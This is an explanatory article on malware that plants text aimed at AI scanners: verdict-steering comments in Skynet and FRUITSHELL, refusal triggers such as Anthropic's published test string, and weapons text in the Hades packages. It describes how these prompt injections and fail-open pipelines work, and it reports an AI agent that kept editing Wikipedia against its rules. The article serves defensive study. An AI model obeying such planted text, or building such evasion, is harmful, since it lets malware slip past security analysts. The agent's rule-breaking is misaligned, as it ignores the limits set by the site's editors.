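# AI safety refusals as a way for malware to avoid analysis

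## How language models read malware, and why they refuse

Malware is software that deliberately does harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a computer. Security teams now use language models, AI systems trained on text that can read code and answer questions about it, to sort suspicious files and explain what they do. Safety training has taught most of these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. In 2026 security companies began to report malicious files whose authors had planted refusal triggers, pieces of text apparently meant to make the model decline the job so that nobody would examine the harmful code. Whether a trigger works depends on the stage at which analysts use the model, and on what the surrounding software does when the model doesn't answer.

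### What malware analysts do

Analysts usually start with triage, quickly sorting an unknown file as harmless, malicious or in need of a closer look. A closer look often means static analysis, in which the analyst examines the file's type, the readable text inside it and the system functions it calls, without running it. The analyst may also run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what it changes and which servers it contacts.

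Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled or disguised code, takes the most labour. Compiling turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions and usually strips out the names and comments that made it legible. So the analyst has to rebuild the logic with a decompiler, which translates machine instructions back into something closer to source code. Malware authors make this harder through obfuscation, rewriting code so that it works the same but is hard to read.

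VirusTotal, a Google service that checks uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines, receives over two million samples a day. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that even in large operations, human analysts reverse engineered fewer than 1% of new files. The work is also hard to automate by conventional means. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) points out that no program can mechanically confirm that a file is malicious, and that many features, such as protection against reverse engineering, don't show whether a file is malicious or benign.

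Language models offered a way to read more of these files. In April 2023 VirusTotal introduced Code Insight, which writes plain-language summaries of what code does. At first it covered some of the uploaded scripts written in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, and it used only the file's content, not the antivirus results. In its launch announcement, VirusTotal (2023) said that attackers were highly likely to develop ways around the tool and that it was crucial for a human analyst to oversee the output.

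### One package in an AI-assisted pipeline

Suppose a company screens outside software before its developers install it, and a suspicious package arrives from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. A script in the package runs automatically during installation and decodes a long block of scrambled characters into working code. That hidden code is the payload, the part of a malicious file that does the harm.

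The pipeline begins by extracting text. The files in a JavaScript package are already text, including the comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how the program runs. Compiled programs need more preparation. For Apple software, Quintero and colleagues describe extracting the points where the program starts running, the main functions it shares with other software, relevant strings (stretches of readable text) and summaries of selected functions. The complete decompiled code of a large program would often exceed a model's input limit, and would be too slow and expensive to process at VirusTotal's volume. The condensed version goes to Google's Gemini model in a single request.

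When software extracts text from a malware file and submits it to a language model, that text can include readable sentences planted by the malware's author. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, treats this as a new layer for attackers to target. Planted text acts on the software that submits the file's text to the model, while older evasion methods, such as encrypting parts of a program or checking for debugging tools, obstruct examination of the program itself.

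The model then receives a request. Cohen (2026) describes the typical form in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, an article for the software security company JFrog. A standing instruction tells the model that it is a malware analyst and should say whether the file is dangerous, and the file's contents follow directly after. For the npm package, a good answer would point out the scrambled block that the script decodes and runs. Cohen says models are good at flagging this pattern even when they cannot decode the block.

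A language model's analysis can help find malware that antivirus engines miss. On 18 October 2025 VirusTotal ran Code Insight on 9,981 Apple binaries (compiled files) that it had never received before. The model labelled 164 of them malicious, while the antivirus engines together flagged 67. Human reviewers confirmed several pieces of malware that no engine had detected. They also traced 30 false alarms to Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. Many of the model's extra detections were less clear-cut, such as adware and programs that generate licence keys. One was a harmless component of a decompiler, which the model described accurately but wrongly labelled malicious. Quintero and colleagues call the vast majority of the findings technically sound but give no overall error rate.

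*Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) tested seven models and found that they often noticed suspicious fragments but missed the decisive evidence, or failed to piece the fragments together into an account of the attack. Those two failures made up over 58% of the errors. *LCC-LLM* (2026) notes that models can also invent claims about a threat that nothing in the code supports. A pipeline can therefore go wrong in many ways even if the malware's author doesn't interfere with it.

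At the end of the pipeline, ordinary software reduces the model's answer to a verdict that other systems can act on. In June 2026, VirusTotal added a second AI engine that checks extensions for code editors and labels them benign, suspicious or malicious (VirusTotal, 2026), and a refusal fits none of these labels. Google Threat Intelligence's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026) gives customers a query that finds every add-on for the AI agent OpenClaw that Code Insight has judged malicious. A file that never received a verdict would not appear in the results.

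Some systems make many requests to a model before they classify a file. Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft announced in August 2025, first uses automated tools to identify a file's type and structure. It then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of the order in which parts of the program can run. The model analyzes the important functions with decompilers and other tools, and the system adds each result to a "chain of evidence" that people can audit later. A validator can compare the claims in the system's report with that evidence before the system classifies the file as malicious or benign.

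Microsoft tested Project Ire on a public collection of Windows drivers (programs that let the operating system control hardware). Of the files it flagged, 98% were malicious, and it caught 83% of the malicious files. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that none of its other automated tools could classify. Of the files it flagged there, 89% were malicious, but it caught only 26% of the malicious files. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire* page, the system will ship within the company's Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer.

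When a tool analyzes a file with a single request, as Code Insight does with Apple files, a refusal would probably end the analysis. When the analysis is spread over many requests, a refusal could leave a gap in the evidence, and the report might still look complete.

### Training, guardrails and missing answers

A refusal occurs when the model or its guardrail declines the task, leaving the analyst without an analysis. It can come from the model's training or from a filter around the model. How the pipeline handles the missing answer is a separate matter. These three are easy to confuse when explaining what triggers refusals.

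Safety training changes the model itself by training it on examples until it declines new requests of a similar kind. The model writes these refusals in ordinary sentences, like the rest of its output. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists them as standard text responses. Software can detect such a refusal only from its wording.

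A guardrail is a filter, separate from the model, that checks the model's input or output and can block the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that the company uses in addition to Claude's safety training. A first check that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which considers the question and answer together. The filter is not entirely separate from the model, because the first check reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Still, the filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise have given. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the block can come before any output or partway through, and developers should discard any partial output. The same guide lists "cyber" and "bio" among the categories of refusal,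 and warns that legitimate work in either field can trigger one.

Guardrails rarely misfire in everyday use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. That rate covers customers in general, so it is a poor guide to how often the filter refuses files whose authors chose the text to trigger it.

In several of the public cases, the refusals may depend more on guardrails than on training. The planted text in some of them concerned weapons, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that monitor that model's inputs and outputs for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sometimes block legitimate requests. Cohen, who gave one such file to several models, also attributes the refusals to guardrails and reports seeing models identify the malicious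 code before a filter deleted their answers. This is good evidence for the cases Cohen watched but weaker for others, because an outside tester sees only what the company's service returns.

A company can loosen a filter for particular customers without retraining the model. Anthropic offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals whose identity and work it has checked. Its classifiers may otherwise interrupt malware analysis, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

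Whether either kind of refusal lets a malicious file through depends on the pipeline. A pipeline fails closed if it holds a file with no verdict for further checks, and fails open if it lets the file through. Makers of conventional scanners have long had to provide for missing results. In documentation from the security company OPSWAT, if the analysis engine crashes, the file gets the verdict "unknown" and goes on to malware analysis, while "no threat" requires no action. Broadcom's *Verdict* reference also separates analysis errors from benign results. Cohen warns of AI scanners that treat "no answer" as "nothing found".

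A programmer can accidentally build a scanner that approves files the model refused to analyze. When Anthropic's filter blocks a request, the response still carries the HTTP status code for success, and its content may be empty. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss the refusal. Refused requests in a batch are also marked as succeeded. A script that approves a file unless the answer contains the word "malicious" would approve it when the response is empty. Answers can also be lost for reasons other than refusals. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, lists length limits and oversized inputs alongside guardrails and content filters among the reasons a model's output can stop.

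A service that fails closed has to hold every file the model refuses to analyze, which becomes a bigger burden as the number of files grows. If a service received two million samples a day, as VirusTotal does, and the model refused 0.05% of them, it would have to hold about 1,000 files a day. The real number could be much higher, since suspected malware is more likely to set off a cybersecurity filter than ordinary customers' requests are.

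### Instructions and data in the same text

A file's author can influence its analysis because a language model receives the analyst's instruction and the file's contents as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Developers can mark where each part begins and train models to give the instruction more weight, but that weighting is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. The security company ESET has studied a case of planted text that it named GuardBreaker. ESET's *GuardBreaker* article attributes the problem to the architecture of current models, which process trusted instructions and untrusted content "without dependable boundaries between the two".

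Prompt injection is text that a model may treat as an instruction, placed inside material the model is given. Cohen compares it to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form and the database carries it out. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

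Malware authors have planted text for two purposes. Verdict steering is meant to make an AI system call the file harmless. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a program uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a passage telling the model to drop its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the file on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. A refusal trigger succeeds if the model or its guardrail gives no verdict, and it contains no argument that the file is safe.

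Steering works only if the model follows the planted text or treats it as true. A refusal trigger may need neither, because a filter that screens for weapons content can flag a passage even when the model has correctly treated it as part of the evidence. Better separation of instructions from data should therefore weaken steering, but it may do much less against triggers that act on a guardrail. ESET classes GuardBreaker as a simple attempt at prompt injection. That label fits well if the model treats the planted passage as a user's request and declines it, but less well if a filter has flagged the subject matter, because then no model has followed an instruction.

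Successful steering is also harder to notice than a refusal, because it produces a wrong verdict in the normal form and nothing in the response marks it as false. Any pipeline that checks for refusals can detect one, and so can any analyst working directly with the model. VirusTotal (2025) offers Code Insight inside IDA Pro, a widely used reverse-engineering program, where an analyst can ask about one function at a time. An analyst who gets a refusal there knows immediately that the answer is missing and can read the function by hand, though this takes some time.

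## Malware that tells the AI it is harmless

Verdict steering appeared in malware before refusal triggers did. The earliest known example, a script called FRUITSHELL, dates from about January 2025, and Check Point published an analysis of a second case that June. Reports of refusal triggers began only in 2026. Researchers have had longer to study steering, so its record offers a rough baseline for how often planted text persuades a model to change its answer.

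Cisco Talos warned in an August 2026 newsletter that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that handing the case to a person takes time the attacker can use. If a model instead wrongly judges a file harmless, the case may never reach a person.

### The June 2025 prototype

Check Point's June 2025 case was a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal. Its author apparently named it Skynet, which is also the name of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that dates back to at least 2012. Check Point Research considered the new program much more rudimentary than the botnet.

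Skynet first stops if it finds a particular file, apparently an off switch for its author, or if it isn't running from the Windows folder for temporary files. It then looks for traces of a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind that sandboxes use. After these checks, it tries to read the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and a list of servers the user has connected to. It also unpacks and starts a copy of Tor, software for anonymous communication, as a relay that someone could use later.

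Much of the program is unfinished. It prints the data it collects instead of sending it to anyone, and it prepares resources that it never uses. Two of its three file paths are in Linux notation, although it is a Windows program. Check Point Research was inclined to call it an isolated component, a test drive or a proof of concept.

The author put some work into conventional concealment. The program encrypts most of its strings and contains functions that always return the same value, which make the logic of the decompiled code harder to follow. The researchers had seen more frustrating obfuscation than this.

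According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter account of the same case, the malware's author wrote the passage for AI systems to influence automated analysis, not to deceive a human reader. The passage imitated the model's legitimate user, assigned the model a new role and asked for an acknowledgement worded as a verdict that the file was clean. If a model had complied, software that reads only the verdict would have recorded the file as harmless.

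Check Point also warned that planted text might lead a model to run malicious code. By mid-2025 some analysts were connecting models to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. Some of these set-ups let the model run commands on the analyst's computer, so a model that followed instructions in planted text could do more harm than mislabelling a file.

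Check Point tested the file on an analysis system of this kind, after making sure the model could do no damage. Neither o3 nor GPT-4.1 obeyed the planted text. In a shorter account, Check Point adds that the system's model labelled the file malicious and noted that the file was attempting a prompt injection attack, so the planted text became further evidence against it.

This failure is weak evidence about verdict steering in general. Check Point Research reports trying two models from one company on a single passage, which it considered poorly written. It limited its conclusion to its own set-up and expected later attempts to improve. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) reported that planted text could still overturn or soften the verdicts of leading companies' models, and that a defensive prompt only partly prevented this.

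Nobody has established why Skynet's author included the passage. Check Point Research suggests practical interest, technical curiosity or a personal statement, but says it is speculating. The upload to VirusTotal doesn't reveal the motive either, because anyone can send a file there, including its author, a victim or a researcher. Skynet is good evidence that by June 2025 someone had thought of steering an AI's verdict, but it doesn't show that anyone had used the method against a victim.

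### A comment that spread between scripts

Check Point called Skynet the first documented case of malware designed to evade AI detection in this way. Fetterman, writing for Talos in October 2026, starts the history with FRUITSHELL instead. Both accounts can be right if FRUITSHELL was written first but analysed publicly later.

FRUITSHELL is a simple PowerShell script that opens a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it. The script's variables are named after fruit to disguise how it works. A two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, says that the file needs no analysis and describes it as a harmless mathematical program, though the script contains no such program.

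Skynet's passage was meant to replace the model's instructions, while FRUITSHELL's comment mostly makes a false statement about the file. The comment also discourages analysis, so a model that accepted it might skip the file and leave the analyst with nothing. The result would look much like a refusal, but it would happen because the model misclassified the file as safe, not because of safety training.

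Sources differ on what FRUITSHELL is for. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses. Fetterman calls it malware and cites a report by Google's threat intelligence group that it was in active use. Both could be right, since criminals can use a tester's tool without changing it. The original author's intention remains uncertain, because a tester might add such a comment to find out whether a client's AI scanner can be fooled.

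In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts, which it attributes to at least four actors. They range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL. None is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so whoever wrote them evidently copied only the comment and added it to unrelated code.

Fetterman infers that these authors expect AI tools to examine their files, which seems right, but their reuse of the comment is weaker evidence that it works. Copying two lines takes almost no effort and can't break the script, so an author has little reason to check the results first. An author may also be unable to check, because security companies don't normally share their scanners' verdicts with malware authors. Attackers can therefore keep reusing the comment for a long time even if it never works, which matters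 for predicting how they will adapt.

Nine is also a minimum, because a search for exact wording misses any script with a reworded comment, and Talos could count only scripts that somebody had submitted. Even if the true number were many times higher, it would be tiny compared with the at least two million samples that VirusTotal receives every day.

### How Talos built its collection

The four malware families in Fetterman's study, FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE, account for 84 distinct samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos classifies them as "AI-Analysis Evasion", its category for malware containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis.

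The 84 samples reflect fewer than 84 separate decisions to plant text. When an author changes a program slightly and releases it again, the result is a new sample in the same family, usually with the same passage. The number of families and independent copyists is a better measure of how widely the idea has spread, and that number is still small.

*Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), a Talos newsletter published the same day as the study, describes planted text ranging from simple comments telling an AI to ignore a file to more elaborate text designed for particular models. The programs containing the text also vary. MANTLEMAZE abuses vulnerable drivers to disable endpoint detection and response software, which watches a computer for signs of attack. It does this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, where ordinary security software has difficulty resisting it.

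MANTLEMAZE adds planted text to a serious conventional attack. A model that isn't fooled by the text at triage could help stop the file before it runs, but once the program is running, its attack on the security software doesn't depend on any model's assessment. Capable malware developers apparently still consider the text worth including, perhaps because it takes so little effort to add.

Talos found its samples with CAIRN, a toolkit it released in September 2026. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the toolkit searches metadata that other tools have already produced about a file, such as its readable strings, its behaviour in a sandbox and its antivirus labels. It never downloads or runs the malware. Up to 24 filters look for different signs of AI use, such as the web addresses of AI companies' services or text addressed to AI analysis systems. Pattern-matching rules then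 check the candidates for further evidence and for links to known malware families.

This approach is fast and lets a small team search a very large number of files, but a file enters the collection only if an earlier tool extracted the planted text and a filter recognised it. The 84 samples therefore can't show what share of malware contains such text, or how much of it Talos missed.

A collected sample does not necessarily correspond to an attack. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples of malware linked to AI from analysis reports, VirusTotal and published research. It had to check them separately against other data, including records from computers that run its security software, to learn how common they were in the real world. The Talos figure of 84 is also a count of samples, not of attacks on real victims.

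### What the 35% result means

Talos also tested whether planted text works. According to the summary at the head of Fetterman's article, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux gives the same percentage but applies it to these techniques in general. Fetterman's version is safer to use because it comes from the study itself. On that reading, 35% is roughly the highest success rate among the techniques Talos tried, and a typical one did worse.

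Neither summary names the models, gives the number of runs or defines a favourable outcome, so the percentage could describe very different situations.

The number of runs determines how precise the figure is. Seven successes in 20 runs is 35%, but a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59% could plausibly produce that result. With 350 successes in 1,000 independent runs, the plausible range narrows to about 32% to 38%. Picking the best techniques after a test also tends to exaggerate their success, since some will have ranked highest partly by luck.

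The choice of models affects what a defender should do. If a test used three models equally often, and the planted text always fooled one and never fooled the other two, the overall success rate would be 33%, close to the figure Talos reported. A company using the vulnerable model would get a wrong answer for every file containing the text, and scanning the file again would not help. Switching to either of the other models would solve the problem.

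Suppose instead that each scan by any model had an independent 35% chance of going wrong. Three scans of the same file would then all go wrong only about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). A company could protect itself fairly well by scanning each file three times and holding any file that failed even once, though it would pay for three requests per file and hold more harmless files by mistake. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

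A favourable outcome could be a malicious file that the model calls harmless, or one that it downgrades to suspicious. A file called harmless might go straight through to a user, while a suspicious one would probably still be examined more closely, but later than it should be. If Talos counted both, fewer than 35% of runs may have ended with a clean verdict.

Measuring the effect of the planted text also requires knowing how the models did on the same files without it. The tests of seven models in the previous section found that models sometimes miss malicious code even when nobody is trying to mislead them. If a model cleared 10% of the files without the planted text and 35% with it, the text would have added 25 percentage points. A proper comparison would run each file with and without the text and count only the verdicts that changed.

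Even with these uncertainties, the result is more worrying than Check Point's. A scanner that wrongly cleared a third of the malware containing planted text would be inadequate as the only defence. Its mistakes would do less harm in a service where antivirus engines and a sandbox also examine the file, because the text has no effect on tools that don't interpret sentences. Fetterman describes the technique as taking little effort but working inconsistently. It can also backfire, as it did when Check Point's model cited the planted text as evidence of an attack.

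The 35% is not a reliable estimate of how often refusal triggers work. Cadieux describes the tests as attempts to steer the AI's verdict, and FRUITSHELL's comment is plainly meant to get a verdict of harmless. Neither summary identifies any of the other three families as aiming at refusal, although Talos defines the category broadly enough to include refusal triggers, and a missing analysis could count as an outcome in the attacker's favour. Refusal triggers also work by a different mechanism, setting off a guardrail, so their success rate could be much higher or lower.

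### Whether planted text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that text of this kind must be in plaintext, meaning readable and unencrypted, and can therefore always be detected. Accordingly, Cadieux advises security teams to treat commands inside a program as suspicious if they are addressed to analysis systems. Skynet fits this argument well because its author encrypted most of the program's strings, but the passage for AI systems was readable and Check Point's researchers could easily pick it out.

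The claim is most convincing for the text the model receives. Planted text has to be intelligible to the model to persuade it, so a filter placed just before the model receives the same words. The claim is weaker for the original file, because analysis tools may decompile, decode or run the file before they pass anything to the model, and their output can differ from what a simple scan of the file would find. Defenders therefore have good reason to check the model's input as well as the file.

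Talos's collection can't confirm the claim, because CAIRN finds these samples by searching for readable text addressed to AI systems. Every sample found that way will contain readable text, even if other malware doesn't. A fairer test would take a random selection of malicious files, record everything a pipeline passed to its model, and search that record for planted text. Researchers could then count how many of the planted passages a scan of the original files had missed.

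Readable text can also be hard to recognise as an attack. Many legitimate programs now use language models and contain instructions to them, and security tools and research files may contain prompt injections for testing. A rule that flagged every instruction to an AI would raise false alarms about all of these. Cadieux recommends treating such language as a signal, which seems to mean a reason for further checks, not a verdict. The FRUITSHELL comment is easy to detect because a search for its exact wording finds the original and all nine copies. Detecting reworded versions would require a rule that matches on meaning.

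A rule that looks only for commands would also miss some cases. FRUITSHELL's comment is largely a false description. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses the Hades packages, which contain text about weapons that may work through its subject matter. Defenders would need to look for these kinds of content as well as for instructions.

Fetterman mainly recommends building AI tools that treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. That would defeat Skynet's passage, which works only if the model obeys it. But a model can treat a comment as evidence and still believe a false description in it, so it also has to compare the comment with the code. In FRUITSHELL's case the comparison is easy because the comment describes a mathematical program, while the script opens a connection to an attacker.

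## The test string that made Claude refuse

A false comment like FRUITSHELL's works only if the model treats it as true. For a time, a fixed string of characters could stop Anthropic's Claude models without any such deception. Anthropic had published the string so that programmers could test how their software handled a refusal. Other people then put it in places where Claude might read it, including web pages, a Wikipedia discussion page and a GitHub account loosely connected with the Shai-Hulud malware.

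### Why developers needed it

Claude can stream its answers, sending the text in pieces as the model produces it, so a user may already be reading an answer when a filter cuts it off. Anthropic told developers in the 2025 version of its guide to these refusals that the response would carry a marker showing that a filter had intervened, but no message for the user. The developer's software had to detect the marker, supply its own explanation and clear the refused exchange from the conversation.

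Programmers normally want to test such code before customers depend on it. Using a forbidden request is awkward, because the programmer has to write something that breaks Anthropic's rules and can't be sure whether the filter or the model itself will refuse it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, describes the string as a way to produce the same refusal every time, including in cases such as an answer that stops halfway. Anthropic also documented a second string, for testing how software handles hidden parts of the model's reasoning, but Frichette found it much less reliable.

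### How a test became a risk

The test was harmless as long as only the developer could put the string into Claude's input. But many applications also give Claude text written by other people, such as web pages, support tickets and error logs. Anyone who could add the string to that text could stop the application from getting an answer. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its users.

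Frichette calls this a risk in how developers connect Claude to other material, rather than a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems only partly fair. Developers choose what to include in a request, but Anthropic chose a trigger that is sent in the same text as the data. If the trigger had been a separate setting in the request, text in a file or web page could not have activated it.

Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, warned in January 2026 that someone could put the string in a malicious program to prevent analysis. Moratti also reported that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's page about the string and asking what it was seemed to break the conversation. This would be expected if Claude fetched the page, which contained the string.

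In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik examines how the test string could affect automated security reviews. In some of these systems, a model reads the submitted material first and decides which checks to run. If the model stops then, the system runs no checks and collects no evidence, but its records may look as though the review finished normally. Olejnik recommends recording such a review as "assessment incomplete" and sending the material through a route that doesn't depend on the model.

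Olejnik also points out that sensitive words can cause refusals, but less predictably than the test string, because the result depends on the company's policy and the surrounding text. Anyone with access to Claude could try the test string. However, the blogger Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, describes some tests in which Claude ignored it.

The string also had disadvantages for an attacker, since it worked only on Claude and a defender could find it by searching for the exact characters. But Frichette notes that it could reveal which company's model an application used, because a sudden refusal would point to Claude. An attacker might find that useful even if the refusal itself did no damage.

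### Why one occurrence could keep blocking a conversation

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so chat software sends the previous messages again with each new one. If the string arrived in the third message, every later request would contain it too, and Claude would keep refusing, however innocent the new messages were. Anthropic warned developers about this in its guide and told them to remove or change the refused turn before continuing.

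Frichette writes that if software saved its conversations, a single entry containing the test string could break all later requests that used that history until an operator stepped in.

In malware analysis, the effect would depend on how the pipeline divided files among conversations. If an AI assistant examined 200 files in one conversation and the third contained the string, the pipeline would lose the analysis of that file and the 197 after it. Starting a new conversation for each file would limit the loss to the third file.

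### Uses on the web

Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal blog to try to reduce spam written by language models. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page, the chat application paused the conversation and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. This is direct evidence that the string could work from a web page, at least in Anthropic's own application, but not that the blog received less spam.

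A Wikipedia dispute in March 2026 better shows what the string could do to unattended software. An AI agent built on Claude began editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist and created several articles, despite a rule against using AI to write them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that an editor used the string against the agent, which fell silent. Another editor then blocked the account, so the silence alone is weak evidence that the string worked.

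In *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog, clawtom reports that the session ended every time a scheduled program fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where other editors leave messages. The program produced no error message. Its logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which made the agent's own activity look like the cause. The operator removed Wikipedia from the agent's tasks, but the failures continued, probably because earlier sessions had already saved the string in the agent's stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the stored context and added code to replace the string before it reached the model.

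An AI agent wrote that account, so its details should be treated with some caution, but they are consistent with what happened next. About a week after the first attempt, another editor posted the string and the agent kept replying. A Wikipedia editor checked the public history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) also reports the use of text meant to stop Claude-based bots, although it draws partly on the agent's own posts. One simple filter was apparently enough to make the string ineffective against this agent.

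### The Shai-Hulud connection

There is less evidence from malware. Shai-Hulud is a self-spreading program that steals developers' access credentials and uses them to publish infected software packages. On 12 May 2026, what appeared to be its source code turned up on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under the name of TeamPCP, the group thought to be responsible. Other people soon made forks, which are modifiable copies.

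Three security companies connect the refusal string with this leak but disagree about where the string was. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* places it in the GitHub account of a user, agwagwagwa, who had contributed code to a fork. OX Security suspected that this user belonged to TeamPCP, mainly because both used cat themes, but acknowledged it couldn't know.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), an article from SentinelOne's research group about different malware, briefly mentions the case. It says the leaked Shai-Hulud code itself contained the string, but shows no excerpt and names no file. The risk-monitoring company Dataminr gives a third version in a report of 15 May, saying that TeamPCP put refusal strings in attacker-controlled repositories (online code folders), but it doesn't show an example either.

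OX Security's version is the most specific, since it names the account and describes what else was on it. Its wording may have caused some of the confusion. OX Security writes that "the repository" contains the string, which a reader could take to mean the repository of leaked malware. But the same sentence explains that the string is meant to keep Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from analysing the user's profile.

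Two technical analyses offer some indirect support. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) examines a copy of the code that the company obtained before GitHub removed it. It lists eight pieces of text that can help identify the malware, and the refusal string isn't one of them. The string is also absent from its list of capabilities that earlier reports had missed, although that list includes the malware's abuse of AI coding assistants. According to Phoenix Security's *Sha1-Hulud / Shai-Hulud*, searching the finished malware's readable text reveals no plaintext indicators. If that is right, the infected packages probably didn't carry the string in readable form, whatever the source code contained.

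The published evidence favours OX Security's account, but the leaked code may also have contained the string. Neither analysis was designed to find a refusal string, so its absence from their lists doesn't rule it out. Anyone with an unaltered copy of the leak could check with a text search.

None of the three companies reports that Claude refused to analyse Shai-Hulud. Frichette's page mentions one other use in the wild, labelled "Vibe reversing" malware, but doesn't describe it. Published reports show interest in using the string to hide malicious work, but none describes a case where it let malware through.

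### How the string stopped working

The string may already have stopped working by the time OX Security found it. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026, but doesn't give the day.

Anthropic also removed the sentence that offered the string from its documentation. The sentence is missing from *Streaming refusals*, a later version of the 2025 guide with examples for Claude Opus 4.7, and from the current version, which has examples for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither version mentions the removal, so the evidence for the patch itself comes from Frichette. Misuse is the likely reason for the removal, and one of Aphyr's readers had predicted that Anthropic would take the string out of its documentation once it noticed what people were doing.

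It is also unclear what Anthropic changed inside the service. In *Blocking Claude*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes about Aphyr's post, a reader suggested that Claude could obey the string in a developer's direct request and ignore it in material a tool had fetched. That would have protected the Wikipedia agent, but it would have given less protection to the scanners Cohen describes, which send the instruction and the file together.

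Developers have lost a convenient test, but they can still write an imitation refusal and feed it to their own software. Anthropic's current guide describes the format, which now includes a category and a short explanation. Developers can use an imitation to check whether their software recognises a refusal and recovers from it, but not whether the live service still sends refusals in that form.

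### The comparison with EICAR

Both clawtom and the Tildes reader compared the string with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately detect as if it were a virus. AMTSO, which sets standards for testing security software, describes the file's purpose in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) as checking that such software is installed and active. The EICAR file and the Claude string both let people test a safety system without using anything dangerous.

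EICAR's test file has tighter limits on its trigger than the Claude string, which could work inside a much longer text that somebody else had written. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, the file must begin with a specific 68-character sequence, only blank space may follow, and the whole file can't exceed 128 characters, so working malware with the sequence buried inside it is not a valid test file.

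Antivirus makers haven't always agreed about those limits. Abrams (1999) describes a dispute over whether a scanner is wrong to report EICAR when the string appears in the middle of a file. Some researchers argued vehemently that it is. Abrams thought the specification left the question open, and knew of no study showing that scanners that report it there raise more false alarms in general.

How a tool responds to a test string matters more than where the string appears. An antivirus program that finds the EICAR sequence raises an alarm and normally blocks the file, so a malware author who added it would only make detection more likely. Spam filters have a similar test string, GTUBE, which works in the body of an email alongside other text. Anyone can include it, but the filter then treats their message as spam. The Claude string had the opposite effect because it ended the examination without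 a verdict.

A pipeline that fails closed removes most of this difference, because it holds any file that has no verdict. An attacker could still waste analysts' time by planting the string in many harmless files, but couldn't use it to get a malicious one approved.

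## Weapons text in the Hades packages

In June 2026, security companies found malicious Python packages that contained sentences about nuclear and biological weapons instead of a fixed test string. Guardrails, including Anthropic's, screen for this subject. The packages came from a campaign known as Hades, which grew out of the Shai-Hulud worm.

### An attack through a package registry

Programmers download much of the code they use from package registries, which are public collections of software for a particular language. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the registry for Python, as npm is for JavaScript. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people already trust, so that the victims install the malicious code themselves. Shai-Hulud partly automates such attacks by using each victim's stolen credentials to infect more packages.

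Attackers have used the worm in several campaigns since September 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks*. The Miasma wave hit npm at the start of June 2026, and the Hades wave followed on PyPI. Both are named after phrases the attackers left behind. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* also uses "Miasma" for an attack in March and "Hades" for one in May, so figures published under the same name may cover different events.

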